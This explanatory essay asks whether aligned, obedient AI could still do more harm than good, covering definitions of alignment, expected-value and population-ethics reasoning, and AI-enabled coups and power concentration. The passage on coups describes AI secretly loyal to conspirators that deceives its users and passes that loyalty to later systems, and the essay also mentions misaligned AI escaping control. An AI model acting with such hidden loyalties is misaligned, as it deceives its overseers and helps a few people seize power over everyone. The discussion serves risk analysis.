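# Could advanced AI do more harm than good even if it is aligned?

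## What does "aligned" mean, and what can still go wrong?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people want them to. Most writing about the dangers of advanced AI is about what happens if that effort fails. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, might escape human control. If it were also a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work), people might never regain control. Many who expect superintelligence therefore think the outcome depends entirely on alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes this as the view that outcomes are "effectively all-or-nothing", and rejects it.

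A smaller literature is about what could go wrong even if engineers succeed and AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them want. Those people might use the systems to seize power or fight a war, or they might devote an enormous future to something nearly worthless. Whether such outcomes would count as failures of alignment depends on what "alignment" means, and people in the field use the word in at least three ways.

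### Obeying, serving and doing good

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the phrase "value alignment" has no agreed meaning and that measurements of it are subjective at best. Part of the problem is that people often call a system aligned without specifying for whom, to what degree or by what standard, though *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that alignment is always relative to all three.

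The most modest meaning of "aligned" is obedient to someone's intent. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes an AI that does what it is told from one that does what the speaker means. A hospital manager who tells an AI to shorten the waiting list, for example, does not want it to delete names. Researchers broadly agree that they want AI that grasps the intention. *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, uses the term in this sense. Cotra writes that perfectly aligned systems would not want to disregard their designers' intent, but that this is not enough to make AI good for the world. The intent that counts may be a developer's, a customer's or a government's, and these can conflict. For example, a chatbot that refuses to give a customer a recipe for poison is obeying its developer.

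In a more demanding sense, an aligned AI serves humanity rather than its controller, doing what people in general would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, named this idea "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004. It raises a political problem. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argue that unless some people are to impose their views on others, everyone has to agree on principles for AI to follow. A fair procedure for choosing the principles might be enough, but people would then have to agree on what makes a procedure fair.

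Finally, "aligned" can mean that the AI does what is good. This differs from serving humanity's considered wishes only if people could reflect fully and still be wrong about what is good. They could be if moral facts are independent of anyone's wishes, but not if goodness is simply what people would endorse on reflection.

The word "aligned" is clearest when it refers only to AI that reliably tries to do what the people who control it intend. AI that pursues what is good, or what people would want after full reflection, even when this means disobeying an order, can be called "value-aligned".

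The line between "aligned" and "good" is blurry in places. Gabriel gives the example of a user who tells an AI to "do what is best for everyone". To obey, the AI must solve a moral problem. A reader replying to Cotra under *New blog planned obsolescence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that one old version of the alignment problem was the difficulty of stating a goal that does not lead to terrible things nobody intended. On that version, avoiding unforeseen disasters is already part of alignment, which brings the meaning of "aligned" closer to "good".

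There is a decent reason not to define misalignment by outcomes alone. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann (2026) imagines an AI that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its owners are delighted, and as far as anyone can tell at the time, it has done what they wanted. If transformers go on to cause severe harm decades later, a purely outcome-based definition would make that AI misaligned in retrospect. Almost any harm can count as "unintended" once it has happened, so "misalignment" would come to mean anything that went wrong. Großmann proposes fixing the target beforehand and judging the system against it, which makes it possible for an aligned AI to cause harm and for a misaligned one to cause none.

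### How the definition settles half the question

If "aligned" means value-aligned, the question is mostly resolved. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, considered a world in which people have solved every problem in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. He put the chance of a "strong utopia", a future that realises at least 95% of its potential value, at roughly 100%. The figure is so high because an AI successfully aimed at people's ideals can hardly fail to deliver them. It is not an estimate of whether anyone will build such an AI. It also rests on two substantive assumptions: that human ideals, once worked out, agree well enough to give a superintelligence one target, and that the target is a good one.

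The definition of obedient AI doesn't guarantee good outcomes, because instructions, intentions and preferences "can all be misinformed, irrational, or unethical", as Gabriel and Ghazavi write. An AI that carries them out faithfully will act on those flaws. The outcome then depends on who gives the orders, what they know, and what society lets them do.

People easily misunderstand each other about alignment because they use the word in different senses. This happened in the comments on *Alignment is not all you need*, a LessWrong essay from the training organisation BlueDot Impact. The essay lists problems that would remain even if alignment were solved: races between developers, the dominance of whoever gets advanced AI first, and the loss of bargaining power by people whose labour nobody needs. A commenter objected to the last, arguing that people wouldn't need economic power if AI were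 aligned with human values, because the AI would use resources for their benefit. The essay's author replied that the essay used "alignment" to mean only that AI tries to do what its creators intend, which might suit the creators and be bad for everyone else. The commenter then admitted to having used the word in two senses, and said that if it meant obedience, everything depended on whether the winner of the race would act in humanity's interest.

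Companies also have commercial reasons to build obedient AI. They can collect thousands of examples of good poems or working code, and people can judge the results, but nobody has a comparable data set for "create a just society". Few customers would pay for an AI that overrode their orders to create one. So the aligned AI to worry about is the merely obedient kind, and the claim that it could do more harm than good at least makes sense.

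### The argument in steps

The research organisation AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, 2024) includes a short version of this argument, called "human non-alignment". Its example is a utilitarian (who wants as much wellbeing as possible), a deep ecologist (who values nature for its own sake) and a Christian. The three might well support the same policies today. But if each had unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the world with machines that efficiently produce pleasure, the deep ecologist might return it to wilderness, and the Christian might build magnificent churches. Each might regard the other two futures as a radical loss.

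The first three steps below are AI Impacts' own, lightly reworded. The remainder extend them to the full claim of net harm.

1. People who broadly agree about good outcomes in the present world may, with far more power, choose outcomes that others would find catastrophic.
2. AI may give some people or groups the power to bring about futures closer to what they would choose.
3. So AI that obeys them may bring about a future that is catastrophic by the values of most other people.
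4. Controllers who mean well can also be mistaken, and the aims of many separate controllers can combine into a result that none of them chose.
5. Some of these outcomes would be vast, and nearly impossible to reverse.
6. Once each outcome has its proper weight for probability, the harms exceed the benefits of aligned AI, in comparison with a stated alternative such as no advanced AI or later AI.
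7. So aligned AI does net harm in expectation.

Premises 1 to 5 support the possibility that aligned AI does more harm than good. The conclusion depends almost entirely on premise 6, and a person can accept the first five and still think aligned AI is very likely to do more good than harm.

The defence of premise 1 relies mostly on thought experiments. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who holds that moral systems agree about everyday matters because people fitted them all to the same everyday cases. Under all of them, charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. Far from those cases, he argues, nothing keeps the systems in agreement. The page also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who compares classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, with negative utilitarians, who care only about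 reducing suffering. The two groups look almost identical, but Carlsmith suggests that with enough power the first would aim for bliss and the second for nothingness.

Grace adds that people with compatible goals can still come into conflict over resources. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes would satisfy both. But both projects need energy, and if there is too little to complete both, each person has a reason to take what the other is using. This argument applies only to people whose goals can always absorb more resources. Most people have more limited goals, such as a pleasant house, healthy children and a bit of respect, and do not need a galaxy's resources to meet them. The argument applies most strongly to ideologues and the very ambitious, but they are also the people most likely to seek such power.

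AI Impacts lists two counterarguments, one of which is that human values may be fairly similar, possibly after extensive reflection. The utilitarian and the Christian might each discover, after long argument, that they had misunderstood what they cared about. But this counterargument works only if powerful people reflect before they act, and an obedient AI does not make them do so. A ruler can order it to build the churches without reflecting first.

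The other counterargument is that the reasoning applies to anything that empowers humans, so it doesn't distinguish AI from other desirable technologies. AI Impacts partly accepts this, since the underlying problem is human disagreement, and AI might merely bring it on much sooner, before people have the tools to handle it. *Alignment is not all you need* suggests that AI also differs in kind, because the machines of the industrial revolution amplified human work, whereas advanced AI might replace it altogether. A nineteenth-century dictator with steam engines and telegraphs still needed workers and soldiers, who could refuse. This is a fair answer to the objection that AI is nothing special, but it does less to support premise 6, because people have gained enormously in power over the past three centuries and most of them live far better for it. Anyone who expects the next gain in power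 to do net harm has to explain why it would differ from the earlier ones.

### Aligned parts, misaligned whole

Premise 4 does not depend on malicious actors. Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, defends it in a paper published in November 2026. Großmann doubts that alignment has a single fixed target, and that anyone could guarantee hitting it in open-ended use. Großmann then assumes for the sake of argument that alignment succeeds, and concludes that society would still not be safe because "alignment does not generally compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not itself be aligned.

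Testing a single model can justify releasing it only if the assurance from those tests still holds when the model interacts with other aligned models. Researchers now study "collective alignment" as a separate problem, which they would not need to do if the assurance carried over. Even if they solve that problem, the well-behaved group of AIs will still have to deal with companies, courts and voters, all of whom change their behaviour in response, so it will again be unclear whether the assurance holds.

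Some of Großmann's examples are quite mundane. Ensign and colleagues (2018) studied software that sends police to wherever it predicts crime. Officers record more crime in the places they patrol, and the software uses those records for its next prediction and sends still more officers to the same streets. This loop can escalate even if the records are accurate wherever the police go. Shen and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with organisations of several agents, using models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives its AI, Claude. The organisations met their business goals better but did worse on ethics. Großmann also imagines a small gang of hackers whose target runs on unfamiliar software. An aligned AI explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each of these tasks is permissible, but together they let the gang break in.

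Großmann concedes that the studies of groups of agents use different notions of alignment and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Good outcomes can also happen without being guaranteed. People with clashing aims have long lived under laws and markets, often with tolerable results that no one person designed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect people and institutions to keep mediating its effects. Großmann agrees but answers that institutions will themselves adapt to AI, in ways that may create new risks. Premise 4 is therefore possible, but how likely it is remains an open question.

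### What the bad outcomes would look like

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future. He divides these risks into four classes, of which only human extinction requires everyone to die. Aligned AI could contribute to extinction by helping a group that wants mass death to design a pathogen. Another class is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the point at which it has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could ever have. A regime could cause permanent stagnation by using obedient AI to watch everyone and forbid any change that might threaten its rule.

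In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. This class fits aligned AI best, because the machines work perfectly and the problem is the values they serve. The people who lost in each of AI Impacts' three futures would see that future as a flawed realisation. In subsequent ruination, things go well at first, but later developments ruin humanity's prospects. For example, a fair settlement among nations could last for generations until one nation orders its AI to overthrow the settlement. Aligned AI could also do net harm without any of these outcomes, if it left people moderately worse off than the alternative would have.

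The debate about aligned AI is mostly about five kinds of outcome. A few people might use obedient systems to take decisive power over everyone else and keep it. People might slowly lose their influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even though every system does what its owner asks. Before the world has adjusted to advanced AI, rival states might go to war over it, or someone might use it to make a weapon that kills millions. A peaceful and rich future might still fall far short of what was possible, as MacAskill (2025) worries in *Better Futures*. And people with aligned AI might cause far more suffering than ever before, among animals or among digital minds, which run on computers and may have experiences.

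## How is net harm measured?

Aligned AI might lead to any of these outcomes or to a very good one, and nobody knows which. A consequentialist, who holds that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its results, handles this uncertainty by calculating expected value. She gives each possible outcome a probability and a value, multiplies the two, and adds the products to get the expected value of a future with aligned AI. She then subtracts the expected value of a baseline, the alternative to that future. If the result is negative, aligned AI does net harm.

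The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best future that people could realistically reach is worth 100. Aligned AI has a 60% chance of leading to a good future worth 40 and a 30% chance of a mediocre one worth 5. It also has a 10% chance of leading to a terrible future worth −80, in which a lasting dictatorship keeps vast numbers of digital minds in misery. The expected value is

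0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × (−80) = 24 + 1.5 − 8 = 17.5.

Whether 17.5 is a good result depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Its value | Aligned AI minus the baseline | Verdict on aligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | +17.5 | Better than extinction |
| Misaligned AI, if worthless | 0 | +17.5 | Net benefit |
| No advanced AI | 20 | −2.5 | Net harm |
| Best possible future | 100 | −82.5 | Falls far short of the best |

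### Worse than what?

People often confuse three claims about a future with advanced AI: that it is worse than extinction, worse than a future without advanced AI, or worse than the best possible future. A future is worse than extinction if it would have been better for humanity to die out, and few outcomes are that bad. A future can be pleasant and still be worse than the one we would have had without advanced AI. It can also fall short of the best possible future without AI having done any harm, just as someone who wins £1,000 in a lottery with a £1 million jackpot is still £1,000 better off. So even if people with aligned AI would waste most of the future's potential, the AI would do net harm only if people without it would have wasted less.

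Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to treating the world without advanced AI as a risk-free baseline, since about 170,000 people die every day and other technologies also threaten humanity's survival. The baseline of 20 in the table therefore has to be an expected value too. It might represent a 50% chance of a future worth 40 and a 50% chance of extinction, worth 0. Someone who thought extinction was more likely than that might set the baseline at 10, and would then conclude that aligned AI does net good, even though their views about AI hadn't changed.

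Aligned AI now can also be compared with AI developed later. Suppose that a ten-year delay would cut the chance of the terrible future from 10% to 5% and raise the chance of the good one to 65%. The expected value would be 23.5, higher than for either aligned AI now or no advanced AI at all. A government able to halt development everywhere should compare all three options. A laboratory has fewer options if it expects somebody to build superintelligence soon whatever it does, and the relevant baseline for its decision about alignment research may be misaligned AI.

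Assigning misaligned AI a value of zero is also an assumption. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, defines value as the difference that life originating on Earth makes to the universe. By that definition, if Earth's AI filled space with worthless structures, and aliens would otherwise have used that space well, its value would be far below zero. MacAskill and Trammell suggest that, for some comparisons, it is more natural to treat such a takeover as zero. The choice of zero affects what a negative number means, but not which of two futures is better.

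### Putting a number on a future

Numbers such as 40 and −80 are meaningless without a method for arriving at them. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, derives values from gambles. It assigns 0 to extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity, and 1 to a "best feasible future", which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

*No Easy Eutopia* values any other future, F, by comparing F for certain with a gamble that has a probability *p* of the best feasible future and a probability 1 − *p* of extinction. The gamble is better when *p* is close to 1, and F is better when *p* is close to 0, provided F is better than extinction. At some value of *p* in between, the two are equally good, and the paper takes that *p* as the value of F. The good future in the invented example, worth 40 out of 100, is therefore equal in value to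 a gamble with a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction.

Health economists value illnesses in much the same way. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) asked 302 members of the British public about life with seizures from a brain tumour. Respondents chose between ten years in that condition and a gamble that would lead to either ten years of perfect health or death within a week. On average, they valued life with at least one seizure a week that impairs awareness at 0.337, which corresponds to accepting about a two-in-three risk of death for a one-in-three chance of full health. People can at least roughly imagine a seizure, but nobody has much idea what it would be like to live in the best feasible future, so any value for *p* is far less reliable there.

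Valuing a future worse than extinction requires a different gamble, between that future and the best feasible one, with certain extinction as the alternative. A value of −80 means that the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the best future is above about 44%, because 0.444 × 100 − 0.556 × 80 is roughly zero. This procedure sets no lowest possible value. Health economists have the same difficulty with conditions that patients consider worse than death. *The QALY is ableist*, a critique of the standard measure of health benefits, notes that researchers usually cut these values off at −1, rather arbitrarily, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the average. A similar cut-off for futures would exclude by convention the outcomes that worry people most.

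The method also requires consistent preferences. A person must be able to rank any two prospects, rank them transitively (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), and meet two technical conditions on how rankings behave when probabilities change. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable moral views don't rank every pair of prospects. Someone might have no opinion, even after a lot of thought, on whether a world of contented monks is better than one of restless inventors, and for that person some questions about net harm have no answer.

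A low score can also mislead. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse warned that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one might be far better than the world today, even though it sounds barren. Its joy and freedom would be real. The present world, continued indefinitely, might score even lower.

### Surviving times Flourishing

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill uses this scale to split the value of the future into two factors. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if people avoid one. The future's expected value is then approximately S × F, because the near-zero futures add almost nothing.

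MacAskill and Trammell count humanity as "surviving" only if the value of its future is not near zero, meaning within a tenth of a percentage point of the value of extinction. Humanity can therefore fail to "survive" without dying out, for instance if a worthless AI takes over and keeps a few people alive.

MacAskill's example sets Survival (S) at 80% and Flourishing (F) at 10%, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Guaranteeing survival without changing F would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Raising F to its maximum without changing S would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. On these figures, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. If S were 95% and F were 5%, raising F to its maximum would add 361 times as much as guaranteeing survival.

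MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, accepts that this argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely. A commenter, Seth Herd, replied that aligning AI is too difficult for anyone to be very confident of survival. If S were 10% and F were 50%, the loss from failing to survive would be nine times as large as the loss from failing to flourish.

The two factors may also be linked. MacAskill and Trammell imagine a world that is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world is 95% likely to be badly run, because a catastrophe is much more likely there. Expected F is then only 1.9%. According to a note to *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, expected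 F could even be negative on some moral views, in which case preventing the catastrophe would do harm.

The model measures how far the future falls short of the best one, not how it compares with what people would have had otherwise, so a low F does not mean that aligned AI is harmful. Applying the model to net harm requires estimating how aligned AI changes S and F. It might raise S by helping to prevent pandemics, and lower F by helping a small group take power. As an invented example, if S rose from 80% to 90% while F fell from 10% to 8%, their product would drop from 0.08 to 0.072, making the future safer but worse in expectation.

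The line between the factors can be awkward to draw. A coup lowers S if it destroys nearly all value, but F if it leaves a mediocre society. S-risks, the risks of suffering on a vastly greater scale than any so far, also belong under Flourishing. They can make F negative, in which case increasing the chance of survival makes the expected future worse.

### Which moral assumptions move the sum

Net harm depends heavily on whose wellbeing counts, so two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about it. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, including that of people who may never be born. Future people then dominate the calculation. Bostrom (2003) estimated that each century of delay in settling our local supercluster would forfeit about 10³⁸ potential simulated human lives. Yet Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should put safety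 far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so raising the chance of ever settling them by one percentage point is worth more than ten million years of delay.

On a person-affecting view, only people who will exist whatever we choose count, so extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short. In the 2003 article, Bostrom put that loss at roughly 40 years each. A world without advanced AI also looks much worse than it does on the total view, since everyone now alive will probably die within decades. Bostrom's 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if medicine kept their death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the risk that it kills everyone, so it does so at any risk below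 about 97%.

The calculation assumes that the extra years are good. Under a tyranny so cruel that life was not worth living, 1,400 years would be far worse than 40. Bostrom does not fully endorse the person-affecting approach. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he described it as a possible component of a more complex view.

A strict person-affecting view could also raise the invented sum, because it leaves out the miserable digital minds in the terrible future, who would not otherwise have existed. Many philosophers find this unacceptable and make an exception for lives that are not worth living. On critical-level views, another group of population theories, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, so a future full of happy but very short lives might count as worse than extinction.

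Giving suffering extra weight can change the result just as sharply. If the terrible future in the example counts four times as much, its contribution falls from −8 to −32 and the total becomes 24 + 1.5 − 32 = −6.5, which makes aligned AI worse than extinction. The total turns negative once the weight passes about 3.2. In a note to Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill estimates that, given moral uncertainty, suffering deserves more weight than that, roughly four to ten times the weight of happiness. MacAskill still suspects that securing good outcomes matters more than preventing terrible ones, partly because terrible ones seem less common and are hard to prevent.

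Anyone who gives suffering extra weight has to do the same in the baseline. Suppose the world without advanced AI, worth 20, consists of 30 points of happiness and 10 of suffering, much of it on factory farms. If suffering counts four times as much, that world is worth 30 − 40 = −10. If the good and mediocre futures with AI contain no suffering, aligned AI, at −6.5, is worse than extinction but better than no advanced AI. A suffering-focused view therefore makes the future look worse, but it doesn't necessarily make AI look worse than the alternative.

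Discounting gives less weight to harms and benefits the later they occur. At 3% a year, a harm a century from now gets about a twentieth of the weight of the same harm today. If every year were equally good or bad, everything after the first 200 years would get about 0.3% of the total weight. A dictatorship that lasted a million years would count as barely worse than one that lasted two centuries, so much of the worry about lock-in would vanish. Bostrom's 2003 argument for safety over speed holds only if the discount rate is low.

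The measure of net harm also depends on whether wellbeing has an upper limit. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines AI that raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, though Jones admits that the risk figure is made up. If extra consumption keeps adding to wellbeing without limit, though ever more slowly (logarithmic utility), the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years. Consumption then grows 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. Under a standard formula in which wellbeing has an upper limit, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, at a 4% risk. Longer lives are an exception, because they are the same kind of gain as the loss that extinction would bring, and their value does not diminish as the value of extra consumption does.

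The ceiling matters even more for whole futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious strategy with an ambitious one. The cautious strategy has a 90% chance of a "common-sense utopia", a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. A common-sense utopia is a free, happy and peaceful society confined to our solar system. The ambitious strategy has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They also give illustrative values for such futures on three utilitarian views. If we treat the near-best future as the best feasible one and the dystopia as the worst, the expected values are as follows.

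| View | Worst future | Common-sense utopia | Cautious strategy | Ambitious strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit in either direction | −1 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on both good and bad | −1 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| A limit on good only | −10,000 | 0.8 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The ambitious strategy is twelve times as good as the cautious one on the unlimited view, but vastly worse than extinction on the view that limits only good. Averaging the three views doesn't settle which strategy is better, because we must first decide how to compare units of value across the views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find that plausible ways of doing this can favour different strategies.

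A consequentialist can also reject expected value as the way to handle risk. Pettigrew (2022) observes in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that any effort to secure a long happy future also makes a long miserable one more likely. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew judges such efforts by a risk-sensitive rule. One such rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the increase in value to each better outcome in turn, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. In the invented example, this gives −80 + 0.81 × 85 + 0.36 × 35 = 1.45. A world certain to be worth 20 would still be worth 20, so its advantage would grow from 2.5 under expected value to 18.55.

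### Objections to adding up

Someone who isn't a consequentialist could accept every estimate of an outcome's value and still object to choosing between actions by their expected value. Suppose that a coup by a small group with obedient AI has an expected value of 45, and a fair settlement among nations has one of 40. The coup scores higher, but it denies billions of people any say over their own future. Subtracting 10 for the violation of their rights would reverse the ranking, but it wouldn't answer the objection, because 11 extra points of happiness would then be enough to justify the violation. People who believe in rights usually deny that such a gain can justify violating them.

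A sum also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Under Bostrom's threshold, a 97% risk of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and giving each of the rest 1,400 years of life. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42 in both cases. But the second kills nearly everyone to benefit a few, and most people would condemn it no matter how much it raised the average.

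Some utilitarians accept conclusions almost as stark. A reader of MacAskill's post quoted an exchange in which the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that any utilitarian would side with aliens who wanted to replace humanity, even if the aliens would be happier on Earth. The philosopher Peter Singer answered, "Okay, you've just met one." Another reader called this chilling and compared it to supporting genocide. The first reader defended utilitarianism as the best available theory, but said moral uncertainty was a reason to demand very strong evidence before supporting anything that looked like an atrocity.

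MacAskill takes a more moderate position, that good outcomes are one part of morality, alongside limits on what people may do to bring them about and special duties to those alive now. He suspects that even someone who rejects talk of "the good" will need a substitute for it to say that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion slightly unhappy people. Moorhouse likewise distinguishes the plan with the highest expected value from the right plan. *No Easy Eutopia* applies this distinction to the gambles it discusses, arguing that a person might reasonably hope for a risky future over a safe one, yet think it very wrong to impose that risk on everyone else.

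## Could a few people use obedient AI to take lasting power?

In the invented calculation, the terrible future was a lasting dictatorship with a 10% probability. Aligned AI would most likely lead to one through power concentration, in which a very small group gains power over everyone else and nobody can check it. Tyrants are common in history, but none has ruled the whole world or stayed in power for longer than a lifetime. Obedient AI might make both possible.

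### Why rulers have needed other people

Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, special forces commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Officials can also delay carrying out orders, and workers can strike.

*Extreme power concentration*, written by the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives examples of how many people large undertakings have needed. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Anyone who leads that many people has to persuade them that the work is good, or at least tolerable, whereas a leader with an AI workforce would not have to persuade anyone.

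A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose, for illustration, that each recruit has a 5% chance of reporting the plotters. With 100 recruits, the chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With five, it is about 77%.

Coup plotters who keep their plan secret still have to win over the rest of the army once the coup begins. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* notes that political scientists model coups as coordination games, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the other officers do. Backing a failed coup can be fatal, and so can resisting a successful one, so officers have a strong reason to join whichever side they expect to win. Obedient machines would follow orders regardless of which side they expected to win.

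All of this assumes that AI and robots can replace the people a ruler needs. A president with very capable software but a human army would still need the soldiers' cooperation.

### AI that makes a coup easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could seize power using AI it controls. Solving alignment would prevent the more familiar danger, a misaligned AI seizing power for itself, but it would not prevent a human takeover of this kind. They consider human takeover comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected, and they identify three things that make it more likely.

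One risk is AI that is loyal to a single leader. If a defence ministry trained its drones to obey the head of state, nobody could ordinarily tell them apart from drones that obey only lawful orders, because the head of state's orders would normally be lawful. The difference would matter if he ordered them to surround the parliament. American officers swear an oath to the Constitution rather than to the president, and military AI would need some equivalent, as would AI that replaced prosecutors, tax inspectors and police. Both kinds of drone are aligned with somebody, so making AI more reliable doesn't determine which kind a country gets.

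Another is hidden loyalty. A developer, or a few people inside one, might train AI that behaves as its users expect but secretly serves someone else. 80,000 Hours describes how such AI could help build the next generation of systems and pass its loyalty on, until a later system was running weapons for an army that didn't know whom it really served. That system would be misaligned with the army even though it was perfectly aligned with the conspirators. This suggests that an audit designed to catch misaligned goals might also catch hidden loyalties, unless the conspirators were so far ahead technically that nobody outside could understand their systems.

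The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI. A group might not need any official position if it alone had AI far better than everyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. It could hack a country's military systems and disable them or turn them on the government. With a large enough advantage, it might persuade others to give up power, or quickly build a secret army. 80,000 Hours admits that this last version is "even more sci-fi", and it depends on one developer getting far ahead.

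No AI company currently has a large lead over its rivals. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all been within a few months of one another, and that their products are fairly interchangeable. Cotra thinks a small lead could become a large one in an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI. Suppose a firm is three months ahead when its AI takes over its research and makes progress ten times as fast. By the time its closest rival reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. The rival is still three months behind on the calendar, but during those months it faces a far more capable opponent. If research only doubles in speed, the gap is six months' worth of progress, which may not be enough to overpower anyone.

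A coup can succeed without overwhelming force. According to 80,000 Hours, a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the other forces not to intervene.

The best evidence against all this is that mature democracies almost never have coups. The political scientist Adam Przeworski observed that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen, a threshold of about $14,000 per person in today's money. The LessWrong post says Turkey may now be an exception but the general pattern holds. But all the coups in this record needed people. Democracies have relied on a widely shared sense of who is legitimately in charge, on many officials who can block an order, and on the professional norms of their officers. The post points out that each of these protections assumes a usurper who needs many humans to cooperate. So the record is reassuring about the next few years,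 but much less so about a country whose army and civil service are mostly AI.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that anyone who wanted to control the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country led in superhuman AI, and expand from there. 80,000 Hours is more cautious, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions, and a group that captured one government could still be far from deciding humanity's future.

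### Elections that stop mattering

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar also describes a route to power that needs no coup. She imagines an America where elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the most generous material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what everyone else hears and believes.

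Her profile for 80,000 Hours suggests several ways this could happen. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and educated people pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would weaken. Elections might also come too rarely to have much influence if the economy and technology changed completely between them. And people who relied on AI for advice might get advice that favoured the company that made the AI.

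In a fictional scenario in the profile, an American firm, Apex AI, provides the advisory systems for a government council that oversees AI. The president wants to block Apex's merger with a rival, but the council's economic models predict that blocking it would wreck the economy and let China overtake the United States. The proposal is quietly dropped. Voters' own AI advisers mostly run on models from the same two firms, and voters who ask them about the merger hear persuasive arguments that it is in the national interest. A court could not easily identify any law that anyone had broken.

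This route is harder to assess than a coup because it has no single decisive moment, and rich people and companies already influence elections and governments. A group that no longer needed anyone else's cooperation would be new. Voters could still legally remove it, so the route works only if they are too contented or too badly informed to do so. 80,000 Hours describes interference with people's understanding as the least studied part of its argument, and doubts that such interference would be enough by itself. People may resist persuasion better than pessimists fear. They might also lose influence without any group of oligarchs in charge, which is the separate problem of gradual disempowerment.

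### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a LessWrong post that links to Forethought's newsletter, gives the most specific estimate. It puts the probability that a group of fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future at about 23%, given that superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment.

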